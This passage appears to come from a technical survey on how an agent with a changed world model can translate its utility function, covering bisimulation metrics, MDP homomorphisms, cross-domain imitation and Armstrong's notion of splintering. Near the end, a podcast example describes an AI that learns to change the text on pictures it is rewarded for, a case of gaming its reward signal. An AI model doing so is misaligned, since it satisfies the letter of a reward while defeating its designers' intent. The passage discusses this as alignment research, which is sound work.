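Ferns and colleagues replace the yes-or-no relation with a distance. After rescaling rewards to lie between 0 and 1, they define it by the equation

$$d(s,s')=\max_{a}\Big(c_R\,|r_s^a-r_{s'}^a|+c_T\,K_d(P_s^a,P_{s'}^a)\Big).$$

The distance between two states is the largest difference between them over all actions. For each action, the formula adds the difference in immediate rewards, weighted by $c_R$, to the distance between the distributions over next states, weighted by $c_T$. Both weights are positive, and their sum is at most 1.

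$K_d$ is the Kantorovich distance between two probability distributions, and the usual way to explain it is with a pile of sand and a hole of the same volume. The distribution $P$ says how much sand lies at each state, $Q$ says how much each state's part of the hole can hold, and carrying a unit of sand from $u$ to $v$ costs $d(u,v)$. The Kantorovich distance is the cost of the cheapest plan that moves all the sand:

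$$K_d(P,Q)=\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\sum_{u,v}\lambda_{uv}\,d(u,v),\qquad \sum_v\lambda_{uv}=P(u),\quad\sum_u\lambda_{uv}=Q(v).$$

Suppose heating a cold room warms it with probability 0.8 in one model and 0.7 in another, and the two models' cold states are at distance zero, as are their warm states. The optimal transport plan moves 0.1 of the probability from warm to cold and leaves the rest in place, so the transport distance between the two outcome distributions is $0.1\times d(\text{warm},\text{cold})$.

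KL divergence ignores the distance between states, so it penalizes confusing two similar states as heavily as confusing two very different ones. For the warm room that turns cold one time in a thousand when heated, de Blanc's criterion gives an infinite penalty, but the transport cost is only $0.001\times d(\text{warm},\text{cold})$.

The distance appears on both sides of its own equation, so one finds it by iteration. The first guess is a distance of zero between all pairs, and each round puts the current distance into the right-hand side to get the next one. Ferns and colleagues prove that the distances rise towards a limit that satisfies the equation, and that two states are at distance zero in the limit exactly when they are bisimilar. After $n$ rounds the error is at most $c_T^n$, so with $c_T=0.9$, 44 rounds bring it below 0.01. Their later paper extends the metric to continuous state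 spaces, under mild continuity conditions, and shows that the iteration reaches the same metric from any starting guess.

Computing the metric is slow because every round solves a transport problem for each action and each pair of states. Ferns and colleagues put the total running time at slightly more than the fourth power of the number of states. They also tried an approximation that sorts states into bisimulation classes and treats all the classes as equally far apart. On a 5-by-5 grid it ran 100 to 10,000 times faster. But when the agent gave heavy weight to distant rewards, raising the permitted distance made the approximation jump from merging no states to merging all of them, so in that case it was not much better than the exact relation.

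### What the distance guarantees

Let $V^*(s)$ be the value of a state, meaning the expected total reward from $s$ under the best policy, with a reward $t$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. Ferns and colleagues prove that

$$c_R\,|V^*(s)-V^*(s')|\le d(s,s')\qquad\text{if }\gamma\le c_T.$$

The theorem assumes $\gamma<c_T$, but the proof also covers $\gamma=c_T$. The proof uses a second way of calculating the Kantorovich distance. If a function on states differs by at most $d(u,v)$ between any two states $u$ and $v$, its averages under $P$ and $Q$ differ by at most $K_d(P,Q)$. A scaled-down value function satisfies the $d(u,v)$ bound at the start of the iteration, when all values are zero, and continues to satisfy it after every round.

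The bound is exact in an example with two absorbing states, which the agent can never leave. One state gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives 0.9, with $c_R=0.1$ and $c_T=\gamma=0.9$. The distance satisfies $d=0.1\times0.1+0.9d$, so $d=0.1$. The values are $1/(1-0.9)=10$ and $0.9/(1-0.9)=9$, which differ by 1. Multiplying this difference by $c_R$ gives 0.1, which equals the distance.

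Usually the bound is looser, because the metric also counts differences between actions that no sensible agent would take. Suppose two absorbing states each have a good action with reward 1 and a bad action whose reward is 0 in one state and 0.5 in the other. Both states have value 10, but the distance between them is 0.5, so the theorem guarantees only that their values differ by at most 5. Counting these differences is partly an advantage for translation, because the agent doesn't know which actions are sensible until it knows what it wants.

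### The metric needs utilities on both sides

The usual bisimulation metric is a problem for translating utilities because it compares rewards. To find the distance between a state in the old model and one in the new model, the agent must already know how good the new state is, which is what the translation is meant to determine.

Guessing the new utilities and then checking them with the metric is still circular. In the world with two identical rooms, suppose the old utility function gives 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, and the new model has rooms A and B with the same dynamics. Whichever new room the agent assigns utility 1, giving the other 0, the metric puts that room at distance zero from the left room, so either guess passes the check.

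An agent can avoid the circle by labelling states with observations. Let $A_s$ be the distribution of sensor readings in state $s$, and let $\mathrm{TV}$ be total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. The corresponding metric is

$$d(s,s')=c_O\,\mathrm{TV}(A_s,A_{s'})+c_T\max_a K_d(P_s^a,P_{s'}^a),\qquad c_O+c_T=1.$$

Every term comes from the two world models, and no utilities appear. In the corridors, where everything is certain, this distance is $c_O$ times the discounted number of mismatched readings that the most revealing sequence of moves would produce. With $c_O=0.1$ and $c_T=0.9$, the distances are:

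| | New 1′ | New 2′ | New 3′ | New 4′ | New 5′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 0.384 | 0.526 | 0.574 | 1 | 1 |
| Old 2 | 0.565 | 0.426 | 0.474 | 0.516 | 1 |
| Old 3 | 1 | 0.516 | 0.474 | 0.426 | 0.565 |
| Old 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.574 | 0.526 | 0.384 |

For example, from the two left ends, moving right three times produces the first mismatch, and then alternating left and right produces another every second move. This gives $0.1\times(0.9^3+0.9^5+\dots)=0.384$.

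Sending each new cell to its nearest old cell gives a sensible map. The ends go to the ends, 2′ goes to 2, and 4′ goes to 3. The middle cell is equally far from 2 and 3, so it is natural to split it evenly between them. De Blanc's hill-climbing found almost exactly the same map, but this method needs no search because the iteration always reaches the same distances.

The guarantee that comes with the map is weaker. It covers a utility function only if the function is smooth, meaning that its value never changes by more than some constant $k$ times the distance. The old utilities $(0,0,0,1)$ require $k$ to be at least 1.9, since old cells 3 and 4 are 0.526 apart and differ in utility by 1. If the correct utility function on the new corridor is equally smooth, the new right end must have utility at least $1-1.9\times0.384=0.27$, because it is 0.384 from the old one. Cell 4′ is 0.426 from old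 cell 3, so its utility can be at most 0.81. These ranges overlap, so the guarantee doesn't even establish that the agent should prefer the right end to the cell beside it.

If we give less weight to the future by setting both weights to 0.5, the right end must have utility of at least 0.875 and every other cell at most 0.5, so the right end is guaranteed to have the highest utility. But the value bound requires $c_T$ to be at least as large as the agent's discount factor, so an agent that plans far ahead can't use the lower weight and keep that bound. It has to choose between a guarantee about the utilities of single states and one about the long-run value of its plans.

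Smoothness is also a substantive assumption about what the designers want. If the thermometer is stuck at low, the cold and warm states are bisimilar, so the distance between them is zero. A goal of keeping the room warm gives these states utilities of 0 and 1, so no value of $k$ makes it smooth. The assumption holds if a state's utility is the average score of its sensor readings, but then the goal is about percepts and needs no translation. The useful cases lie in between, where the goal concerns hidden states and the sensors eventually respond to most of the differences that matter.

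### How de Blanc's criterion differs

Because de Blanc's two maps can mix states, they can produce a good match where no states are bisimilar. Suppose the old model is drinks machine B and the new one is A. If A's humming state maps to an even mixture of B's two humming states, the old model's predictions match the new one's exactly. The match is worse in the other direction, because both of B's humming states have to map to A's only one, which predicts tea with probability 0.5 where the old model gives 1 or 0. With these maps the total penalty is $2\ln2$, or about 1.39 nats. The pullback gives A's humming state the average utility of B's two, which is reasonable because A's drink is not yet determined in that state.

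De Blanc's criterion can also penalise differences that bisimulation ignores. Suppose the new room model has a coin on the floor that nobody ever tosses. It has four states, and cold-with-heads and cold-with-tails are both bisimilar to plain cold. The natural maps drop the coin in one direction and assign heads or tails at random in the other. The assignment is wrong half the time, and because the coin never changes, each of the eight state-action pairs incurs a penalty of $\ln2$. The total is about 5.55 nats, not far below the corridor's 6.88, even though the pullback is perfect. If the coin were tossed afresh at every step, the same maps would score zero. A high score may therefore mean only that the new model's states carry irrelevant details from one step to the next.

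De Blanc's score compares only single moves, so it did not reflect the failure of the translated corridor model after three moves right. The bisimulation metric carries differences back from later states to earlier ones, so that failure contributes to the distance of 0.384 between the left ends. The metric also gives a separate distance for every pair of states. A new state with no counterpart would be easy to identify because it would be far from every old state, whereas its penalty might be hard to pick out in de Blanc's total.

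### Distances between two decision processes

Ferns and colleagues defined their metric within one model. To compare two models, researchers usually pooled the states or defined a two-model version without proving that it behaved like a distance. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, use a metric of the same form, with weight 1 on rewards and $\gamma$ on transport. They prove that it is symmetric, obeys the triangle inequality across three models, and bounds the difference between the optimal value of a state in one model and that of a state in the other.

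They then use it to transfer a policy. Let $f$ map each state of the new model to a state of the old one, and let the agent do in each new state what it would have done in the corresponding old state. The regret of a policy is the value it loses compared with the best policy. In the worst state of the new model, it is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\max_{s'}d\big(f(s'),s'\big)+\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma}\times(\text{worst regret in the old model}).$$

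This bound is smallest when $f$ sends each new state to its nearest old state, so the theory produces a usable map, in the same direction as de Blanc's $\phi$. If the old policy was optimal and every new state lies within 0.1 of some old one, an agent with $\gamma=0.9$ loses at most 2 in total discounted reward, compared with the 10 it would get from a reward of 1 at every step. The bound held consistently in tests on randomly generated 20-state models, with 100 trials at each of nine discount factors. An earlier measure that lacked a proof failed to bound the loss.

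The bound still depends on rewards in the new model, through both the distance and the regret. That suits the applications Tao and colleagues have in mind, such as training a robot in simulation before using it in the real world, because an engineer can define the task in both places. An agent in an ontological crisis has only the old rewards. It could still use observation labels to choose the nearest-state map and copy its old behaviour through it, but it could not use the theorem to bound its regret.

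### Transport between whole histories

*Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently* (Calo, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) shows that the bisimulation metric between two Markov chains, which are models without actions, is the solution of a single transport problem. This problem moves probability between entire histories of states. The cost of matching two histories is the discounted sum of a "ground cost" between their states at each time. If the ground cost is $1-\gamma$ times the difference in rewards, the result is the bisimulation metric. The ground cost can also be a difference between sensor readings, so the theory supports the observation-labelled version for agents that follow a fixed policy.

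In a plan for matching histories, each chain's next state may depend on the past of both chains, but not on the other chain's future. The drinks machines show why. If the plan could use future states, it would pair each tea-bound history of machine B with a history of A that happens to end in tea, and the distance would be zero. Without them, it must pair the humming states before A's drink is determined, and the drinks disagree half the time. With a ground distance of 0.1 for different readings and $\gamma=0.9$, the starting states are 0.405 apart, although no customer could tell the machines apart. Whether that distance should count against a translation depends on whether the designers care which drink, if any, is already determined while the machine hums.

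Calo and colleagues also reduce the problem to a finite system of linear equations and inequalities. For chains the size of the two corridors, the system has 400 unknowns. Their algorithm, Sinkhorn Value Iteration, alternates between adjusting a plan to fit one chain's dynamics and adjusting it to fit the other's. They prove how many rounds it needs for a given accuracy, assuming each adjustment is exact. In practice, crude adjustments worked nearly as well. In one experiment, they compared a nine-cell grid with a larger world made of four rotated copies of it, and the distances showed the expected symmetry between the copies.

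The output is a plan for pairing histories, and one could derive a probabilistic map from it by counting how often each new state is paired with each old one. But those frequencies depend on where the two chains start and on the agent's policy, so two agents with the same pair of models but different policies could end up with different translations.

*A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, Kastner and colleagues, 2023) discusses the MICo distance, which takes less computation because it draws the two next states independently instead of searching for the optimal transport plan. It bounds differences in value for a fixed policy and has improved the performance of game-playing agents. However, a state can be at a positive distance from itself. If tea has reward 1 and coffee has reward 0, machine A's humming state is as far from itself as from B's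 tea-bound state, since two independent draws from A disagree half the time. A translator using MICo therefore could not rely on an exact copy of a state being its closest match.

### Removing the discount

Discounting is mathematically convenient, but some goals don't call for it. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (Zurek, Chen and Hanna, 2026) removes it by treating the distance between two states as the value of a game. A challenger picks an action meant to expose a difference between the states. A matcher then pairs their possible next states, trying to keep the pairs alike, and the challenger collects the difference in rewards at every round. With a discount, the game's value is the metric of Ferns and colleagues. Without one, the equation that defines the metric can have many solutions, but the game still has a single value.

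That value may be infinite, and much of the paper is about when it is finite. One sufficient condition is that whenever the agent takes the same action in two different states, the distributions over next states overlap by at least some amount $\alpha$. The distance is then at most the largest difference in rewards divided by $\alpha$. In the cold-and-warm room, waiting keeps a cold room cold and turns a warm one cold half the time, so the distributions overlap by 0.5. Heating gives an overlap of 0.8. Cold and warm are therefore at most 2 apart, and solving $d=1+0.5d$ shows that the distance is exactly 2. For an agent that wants warmth, the actual long-run advantage of starting warm is 1.25, the expected number of steps to heat a cold room.

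Zurek and colleagues construct a model in which all distinct states are infinitely far apart even though every state can be reached from every other, because the challenger can always keep the matcher from catching up. They respond with "directed" metrics, in which the challenger must always act from the same one of the two states. These stay finite under some further conditions, but they bound the difference in value in only one direction.

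All of these results concern states of a single model with known rewards. They are harder to apply across two models, because the proofs that distances are finite rely on the two histories meeting in the same state, after which the matcher can keep them together. A history in the old model never shares a state with a history in the new one. If both corridors have a reward of 1 at the right end, the challenger can walk both agents to the left wall, move them right three times so that only the old one has arrived, and then alternate left and right forever, gaining a difference in reward on every second move. Without a discount, every old cell is therefore infinitely far from every new one, and the nearest-cell map no longer exists.

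## Homomorphisms between decision processes

Bisimulation compares what the same action does in two states, so it misses matches that appear only after relabelling the actions. In the early 2000s, Balaraman Ravindran and Andrew Barto defined homomorphisms of Markov decision processes that map actions as well as states. If such a homomorphism maps an agent's new model to its old one, both the agent's utility function and its optimal plans carry over to the new model.

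### Mapping states and actions

A homomorphism from a detailed process to a coarser one consists of a state map $f$ and, for each detailed state $s$, an action map $g_s$ from the actions available in $s$ to those available in $f(s)$. All of these maps are onto, so they leave out no coarse state or action. Let $P(s,a,s')$ be the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, let $R(s,a)$ be the expected reward, and let $P'$ and $R'$ be the same quantities in the coarse process. The maps must satisfy

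$$P'(f(s),g_s(a),t)=\sum_{s'':\,f(s'')=t}P(s,a,s''),\qquad R'(f(s),g_s(a))=R(s,a)$$

for every detailed state $s$, action $a$ and coarse state $t$. The first is the earlier condition on merged states, now with relabelled actions. The second requires the rewards to agree.

Each state has its own action map, so the relabelling can differ between states. Ravindran and Barto (2003), in *SMDP Homomorphisms*, give the example of a grid that is symmetric about a diagonal. If cells A and B are mirror images, going east from A and north from B leads to cells that are also mirror images, each one step closer to the goal. A homomorphism can merge A and B by pairing east in A with north in B. Without relabelling, no two cells of this grid could merge. The paper's definition also covers actions that take several time steps, but the durations must match, so it doesn't handle de Blanc's case of two models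 with different time steps.

### Lifting an optimal policy

Ravindran and Barto showed that an optimal policy for the coarse process "lifts" to an optimal policy for the detailed one. The proof starts by guessing that a detailed state is worth as much as its image. Let $V'$ be the optimal value function of the coarse process, and guess $V(s)=V'(f(s))$. An optimal value function must satisfy the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. Substituting the guess gives

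$$\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s''}P(s,a,s'')\,V'(f(s''))\Big]=\max_a\Big[R'(f(s),g_s(a))+\gamma\sum_t P'(f(s),g_s(a),t)\,V'(t)\Big]=V'(f(s)).$$

The first step groups the next states by their images and applies the two conditions. The second step holds because $g_s$ is onto, so trying every detailed action also tries every coarse one. When $\gamma<1$, only one function satisfies the Bellman equation, so the guess is correct. An action is therefore optimal in $s$ exactly when its image is optimal in $f(s)$. So the agent can look up $f(s)$, choose the best coarse action there, and take any detailed action that maps to it.

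To apply this to translation, let the coarse process be the old model and the detailed process the new model, with $f$ as the translation map. The pullback gives each new state $s$ the reward $U(f(s))$, so the reward condition holds automatically. If the transition condition also holds, every plan optimal for $U$ lifts to a plan that is optimal for $U\circ f$ and has the same value.

The agent must start with both models, the state map, an action map for every state, and assurance that the old model is an exact simplification of the new one. The designers must also be content to ignore every distinction that $f$ erases. The theorem holds for any $U$, so it doesn't support this assumption about the designers.

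*Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) points out that the conditions preserve optimal values, but not the values of arbitrary policies. In the room with the irrelevant coin, for example, the policy "heat only when the coin shows heads" has no counterpart in the model without a coin.

### The mirrored corridor

Suppose we change de Blanc's four-cell corridor so that the agent's sensor reads only "end" or "not an end", and suppose the new model is an exact copy of the old one. Let $f$ reflect the corridor, so that $f(i)=5-i$, and let every action map swap left with right.

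This is an isomorphism. Moving left from new cell 2 leads to new cell 1, which maps to old cell 4. Translating first gives the same result, since new cell 2 maps to old cell 3, left becomes right, and moving right from old cell 3 leads to old cell 4. The walls and sensor readings match too. But the pullback of $(0,0,0,1)$ is $(1,0,0,0)$, so an agent that wanted to stand at the right end now walks to the left end, by a route that is optimal by the lifting theorem.

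The map that leaves every cell and action unchanged is also an isomorphism, and it gives the intended goal. If the agent already knew the rewards in both models, the reward condition would rule out the mirror map. In a translation, however, the new model's rewards come from the map itself, so every map satisfies that condition.

De Blanc's fixed motor alphabet excludes the mirror, even though the sensor gives the same reading at both ends. If left must translate to left, new cell 1 must map to old cell 1, the only cell where moving left changes nothing. Moving right from there determines where all the other cells go.

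That protection depends on the commands keeping their meaning. Suppose an engineer rewires the robot so that its "left" command drives it right, and the robot then learns a new model from fresh data. Matching commands by name now pairs each end of the corridor in the old model with the opposite end in the new one, so the robot goes to the wrong end.

### Approximate homomorphisms

Exact homomorphisms are rare. In *Approximate Homomorphisms* (2004), Ravindran and Barto change the grid so that going east from A succeeds with probability 0.9 and going north from B succeeds with probability 0.8. A failed move leaves the agent where it was. Ravindran and Barto would still merge A and B and give the merged state an average success rate, which is 0.85 if both cells count equally.

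The cost depends on three quantities. $K_r$ is the largest error in any reward. $K_p$ is the largest error in the transition probabilities of any state and action, adding up the absolute errors over all the merged states the agent might reach. $\delta$ is the range of rewards in the coarse model. If the agent lifts an optimal policy from the coarse model, its loss in any state is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(K_r+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\delta\,\frac{K_p}{2}\right).$$

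In the grid example, the success and failure probabilities are each off by 0.05, so $K_p=0.1$. If the rewards are accurate and lie between 0 and 1, the bound is 9 for $\gamma=0.9$. That is a very weak guarantee, because no policy can earn more than 10. For $\gamma=0.5$, the bound falls to 0.2, and the most a policy can earn is 2.

The proof doesn't require the coarse model to be an average, so an agent can apply the bound to its old model. The pullback makes $K_r$ zero, and the other quantities come from the two models and the old utility function. The bound then applies to loss as measured by the pullback, so the agent can't use it to check whether the pullback is the right goal.

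The bound can also be far too pessimistic. One map from de Blanc's five-cell corridor to the four-cell one sends the ends to the ends, new cells 2 and 3 to old cell 2, and new cell 4 to old cell 3. Moving right from new cell 2 then leads to new cell 3, which maps to old cell 2, whereas the old model predicts old cell 3. This makes $K_p=2$, its maximum, and with $\gamma=0.9$ the bound is 180. Yet the lifted policy, which always moves right, is optimal. Ravindran and Barto explain that a poor approximation can still give an optimal policy because the agent only needs to identify the best action in each state. They also acknowledge that their definition is loose enough to connect any decision process to any other, though usually with a useless bound.

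Taylor, Precup and Panangaden (2008), in *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*, construct approximate homomorphisms from a distance between states. It resembles the bisimulation metric, but each action in one state can match any action in the other:

$$\delta_d\big((s,a),(u,b)\big)=c_R\,|R(s,a)-R(u,b)|+c_T\,K_d(P_s^a,P_u^b),$$

$$d(s,u)=\max\Big\{\max_a\min_b\delta_d\big((s,a),(u,b)\big),\ \max_b\min_a\delta_d\big((s,a),(u,b)\big)\Big\}.$$

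The distance is zero exactly when some homomorphism merges the two states. Taylor and colleagues prove that it bounds differences in optimal value in the same way as the bisimulation metric and is never larger than that metric. They also tighten Ravindran and Barto's bound by measuring transition errors with transport distance.

They tested the distance on a cross-shaped world with a reward at the centre and four arms of six cells. The natural simplification has seven states, one for the centre and one for each distance from it. As they raised the permitted error, their method quickly reduced the 25 cells to six or seven groups. The ordinary metric tends to merge neighbouring cells first, although neighbours can behave quite differently.

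The extra merging is useful for planning but risky for translation. If the distance compares sensor readings instead of rewards, it is zero between the two ends of the mirrored corridor. The ordinary version gives them a nonzero distance because moving left does different things at each end. Taylor and colleagues note that prior knowledge can restrict which actions may match, so a designer could allow some relabelling without allowing left to match right.

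### Learning the maps

Computing these distances state by state takes a lot of computation, and later systems learn maps with neural networks. *Low-Dimensional State and Action Representation Learning with MDP Homomorphism Metrics* (2021) does this for deterministic processes in which the agent receives observations but not the underlying state. *Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient* (2022) extends the theory to continuous states and actions, so that an agent can learn a policy in the abstract process and lift it to the original process.

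Designers can also supply the symmetry. *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2020) describes a symmetry as a transformation of states paired with a transformation of actions that can depend on the state, much like the reflected grid. *Leveraging Symmetry to Accelerate Learning of Trajectory Tracking Controllers* (2024) applies the lifting theorem to free-flying robots, which lets designers train the robots' controllers on a smaller problem with the symmetry removed.

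All four works require a homomorphism to preserve rewards, and they use it to simplify a process whose rewards the agent can learn from. But an agent translating its utility function has no rewards in its new model. The definition could require sensor readings to match instead, but it would then allow the mirrored corridor.

### Learning a map from shared tasks

Cross-domain imitation is a closer experimental analogue. A robot watches an expert with a different body, viewpoint or physical environment, and must work out how to do the same thing itself. Cross-domain imitation transfers behaviour instead of a utility function, but it also requires matching two sets of states.

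In *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2019) give a robot demonstrations of several tasks in both its own environment and an expert's. The demonstrations can start in different states and run at different speeds, so nobody has to match them frame by frame. The method looks for a "reduction", which is like a homomorphism for deterministic processes but only has to preserve the dynamics along optimal behaviour. If a state and action map to an optimal choice for the expert, they must also be optimal for the robot. With this map, the robot can translate its state into the expert's, find what the expert would do there, and translate the action back. Kim and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is optimal under some assumptions about the two processes.

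Their algorithm trains one network to map states and another to map actions. A third network tries to distinguish the expert's real transitions from translated ones, and the two maps learn to fool it while also reproducing the robot's own demonstrations. In three tests with a known correct answer, the average error of the state map was far below that of the best alternative:

| Environments matched | Error of Kim and colleagues' method | Error of best alternative |
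|---|---|---|
| Two pendulums | 0.057 | 0.72 |
| Pendulum and cartpole (a pole hinged to a moving cart) | 0.178 | 1.62 |
| Two-link arm, seen from two viewpoints | 0.092 | 5.12 |

The maps also worked for new tasks. A two-link arm used demonstrations from a three-link arm to reach for 12 new goals, placed as far as possible from the training goals, and to push a block. Another arm learned to trace letters from demonstrations seen from a very different viewpoint, although its training tasks involved only reaching. Translated demonstrations were about as useful as the arm's own. One competing method did better, but it could use a simulator of the robot's environment for training.

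These results are good evidence that a map learned from a few goals can translate others, but the method depends on someone knowing that both sets of demonstrations show the same task. Kim and colleagues observe that adding tasks tends to leave fewer maps that fit them all, but the tasks also have to be informative. In the mirrored corridor, any number of demonstrations of "go to the nearest end" would fit both maps, while a single demonstration of "go to the right end" in each model would rule out the mirrored map. An agent in an ontological crisis would need at least one goal that distinguishes between the candidate maps in this way, and it would have to know already what that goal means in both models.

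### Comparing distances within each space

Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, do without shared tasks. Their method needs one expert demonstration and a distance within each environment, but no way of measuring distance between the two. It uses the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which compares pairs of points in one space with pairs in the other:

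$$GW^2=\min_u\sum_{x,x',y,y'}\big|d_X(x,x')-d_Y(y,y')\big|^2\,u_{xy}\,u_{x'y'}.$$

Here $u_{xy}$ is the share of weight that pairs $x$ with $y$, and the shares for each point must add up to that point's weight. The best pairing preserves the distances between points as closely as possible. For two four-cell corridors in which each cell has a weight of one quarter, pairing each cell with its namesake makes the sum zero, while exchanging the partners of the first two cells raises it to 0.5. Pairing each cell with its mirror image also gives zero, because reflection preserves distances.

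The same ambiguity appears in their main theorem. Suppose a distance-preserving map between the two environments also preserves rewards, transitions and starting conditions. A policy that minimises the Gromov-Wasserstein distance to an optimal expert is then *isometric* to an optimal policy (some distance-preserving map relates the behaviour of the two), but the minimising policy may not be optimal.

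In practice, the robot receives a higher artificial reward the better its behaviour matches the distances in the demonstration, and it learns by ordinary reinforcement learning. Fickinger and colleagues tested this in three simulated settings:

- In a maze, the learner's version was a reflection of the expert's, and it found an optimal route. The maze's geometry made every isometric version of an optimal route optimal too, so this test could not expose the ambiguity.
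- A cartpole, whose state and action together have five dimensions, learned to swing its pole up from a demonstration by a pendulum with three.
- A two-legged walker imitated a running cheetah. Depending on the random seed, it moved forwards, as intended, or backwards.

The walker example has the same ambiguity as the mirrored corridor, but in a physics simulator. Fickinger and colleagues suggest running several random seeds to find an optimal policy, but choosing the right run requires knowing that the goal was to go forwards. An agent translating its own utility function would have no independent way to choose.

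The method also ignores the order of events, so it can fail to distinguish a demonstration from its reversal. And it needs a sensible distance within each space. Fickinger and colleagues used Euclidean distance between coordinates, but the numbered states of a finite model have no coordinates. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) lists badly chosen distances and neglected time order among the modelling choices that can make such methods fail.

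*TERRA* (2026) instead calculates distances within each environment from transitions and rewards. It proves that, if the state map preserves distances, the Gromov-Wasserstein discrepancy between two environments is at most twice the error of the best approximate homomorphism. A large discrepancy would therefore show that no good distance-preserving map exists, whereas de Blanc's method provides no such warning. But the discrepancy is a minimum over pairings, so a search that misses the best pairing overestimates it and might wrongly rule out a good map.

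### Work since 2025

Recent imitation systems mostly use additional information about how the environments correspond. *Domain-Invariant Per-Frame Feature Extraction for Cross-Domain Imitation Learning with Visual Observations* (2025) takes sequences of four images as input. Besides the expert's recordings, it uses recordings of random behaviour in both environments, which help separate what the environments look like from what the expert is doing. *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (2026) classifies earlier methods by the data they need. Some require demonstrations of shared tasks, while unsupervised methods such as Fickinger and colleagues' need no demonstrations in the learner's environment but require the learner to practise there.

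Robot engineers can often provide part of the correspondence directly. *CEI* (2026) transfers demonstrations between a two-fingered gripper and a dexterous hand, and assumes access to files that describe each robot's joints and shape. *UniLatent* (2026) trains an encoder for each source robot to match a fixed encoder for the target robot, so demonstrations from several robots can share one internal representation. An agent that has learned an unfamiliar model of physics has no equivalent of the robot description files. Its old model can serve as the fixed target only if something establishes which new states correspond to which old ones.

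## Translation when one model refines or only partly overlaps another

A homomorphism sends every state of the new model to a state of the old one. Better models often include situations that the old model did not cover, so some new states have nothing to map to. Stuart Armstrong's *Generalised models*, a sequence of five posts from 2020 and 2021, develops a formalism that allows for such states.

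### Features, environments and probabilities

Armstrong's models have a set of features $F$, a set of environments $E$ and a probability distribution $Q$ over the environments. A feature is a label with a set of possible values, such as the temperature of a room at noon. A feature can take several values at once or none. White light, for example, has many frequencies and no height. A "world" therefore specifies, for every value of every feature, whether the feature takes that value. Two features with two values each give $2^4=16$ worlds. The environments are the worlds that the model covers, such as those in which each feature has exactly one value.

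These models have no separate rules for actions or transitions. But a feature can take a time as an input, so $Q$ can link the temperature now to the temperature a minute later. $Q$ can also be partial. The ideal gas law gives a gas's temperature from its pressure, volume and amount, but it doesn't give the probability of each pressure when only the volume is known.

### Refinement and splintering

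Let $M_0=(F_0,E_0,Q_0)$ be the old model and $M_1=(F_1,E_1,Q_1)$ the new one. In a refinement, the translation map $\phi$ covers only a subset $D$ of the new environments, but it sends $D$ onto the whole of $E_0$, so every old environment has at least one counterpart. Wherever the old model gives the probability $Q_0(A\mid B)$, for sets $A$ and $B$ of old environments, the new model gives

$$Q_1\big(\phi^{-1}(A)\mid\phi^{-1}(B)\big).$$

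$M_1$ refines $M_0$ if these new probabilities are at least as good as the old ones. Armstrong doesn't define "at least as good" precisely, beyond saying it is some mix of accuracy and simplicity. His examples include extending Newtonian mechanics from the Earth to the solar system and replacing the ideal gas law with the more accurate van der Waals equation.

A "refactoring" of the old utility function $U_0$ is a function $U_1$ on the new environments with $U_1(e)=U_0(\phi(e))$. Armstrong, who speaks of reward functions, imposes this condition on every new environment, but it makes sense only on $D$, where $\phi$ is defined. On $D$ the refactoring is the pullback, so the staircase that Colthurst wanted to smooth by interpolation remains. Outside $D$, the refactoring can take any values. Armstrong therefore looks for a *natural* refactoring, one with some further property of naturalness or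 simplicity that he doesn't specify. If there is no unique natural refactoring, he says the refinement "splinters" the utility function.

He gives an example in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an episode of Daniel Filan's podcast on AI safety. An AI receives a reward for pictures of smiling people with "happy" written on them, and none for pictures of unsmiling people with "sad" written on them. It then learns to change the text, so the two features, which had always agreed, come apart. With some illustrative probabilities, the environments are:

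| Picture | Old probability | New probability | Utility by expression | Utility by text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, "happy" | 0.5 | 0.45 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unsmiling, "sad" | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smiling, "sad" | – | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Unsmiling, "happy" | – | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Here $D$ contains the top two pictures, and $\phi$ sends each to itself. The new model is a refinement because, conditional on $D$, each picture has probability $0.45/0.9=0.5$, as in the old model. All three utility functions in the table are refactorings. The first two come from extending $\phi$ to the mismatched pictures by matching expression or text, and the average comes from a probabilistic map that splits each mismatched picture evenly between the two original pictures. A cautious designer might prefer a fourth utility function, which gives both mismatched pictures 0.

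### How much depends on "natural"

Suppose a natural utility function is one that depends on a single feature. One based on expression and one based on text both qualify, so the utility function splinters. But we could also describe the same four pictures by their expression and by whether the text agrees with it. The text agreed in both old pictures, yet their utilities differed, so agreement can't account for the old utilities. Expression is the only natural choice, and the utility function doesn't splinter. If we describe the pictures by text and agreement instead, text is the only natural choice. The same definition of "natural" therefore gives three different results, depending on which features we use to describe the pictures.

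This resembles the philosophical puzzle of "grue", a word for things that are green until some date and blue afterwards. All the evidence before that date fits "grue" as well as "green". Filan raised a similar case with Armstrong. Someone wants a high bank balance, and every day the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a record length. We could extrapolate that they will always want a high balance, or that they will want a low one once the blockchain passes a certain length.

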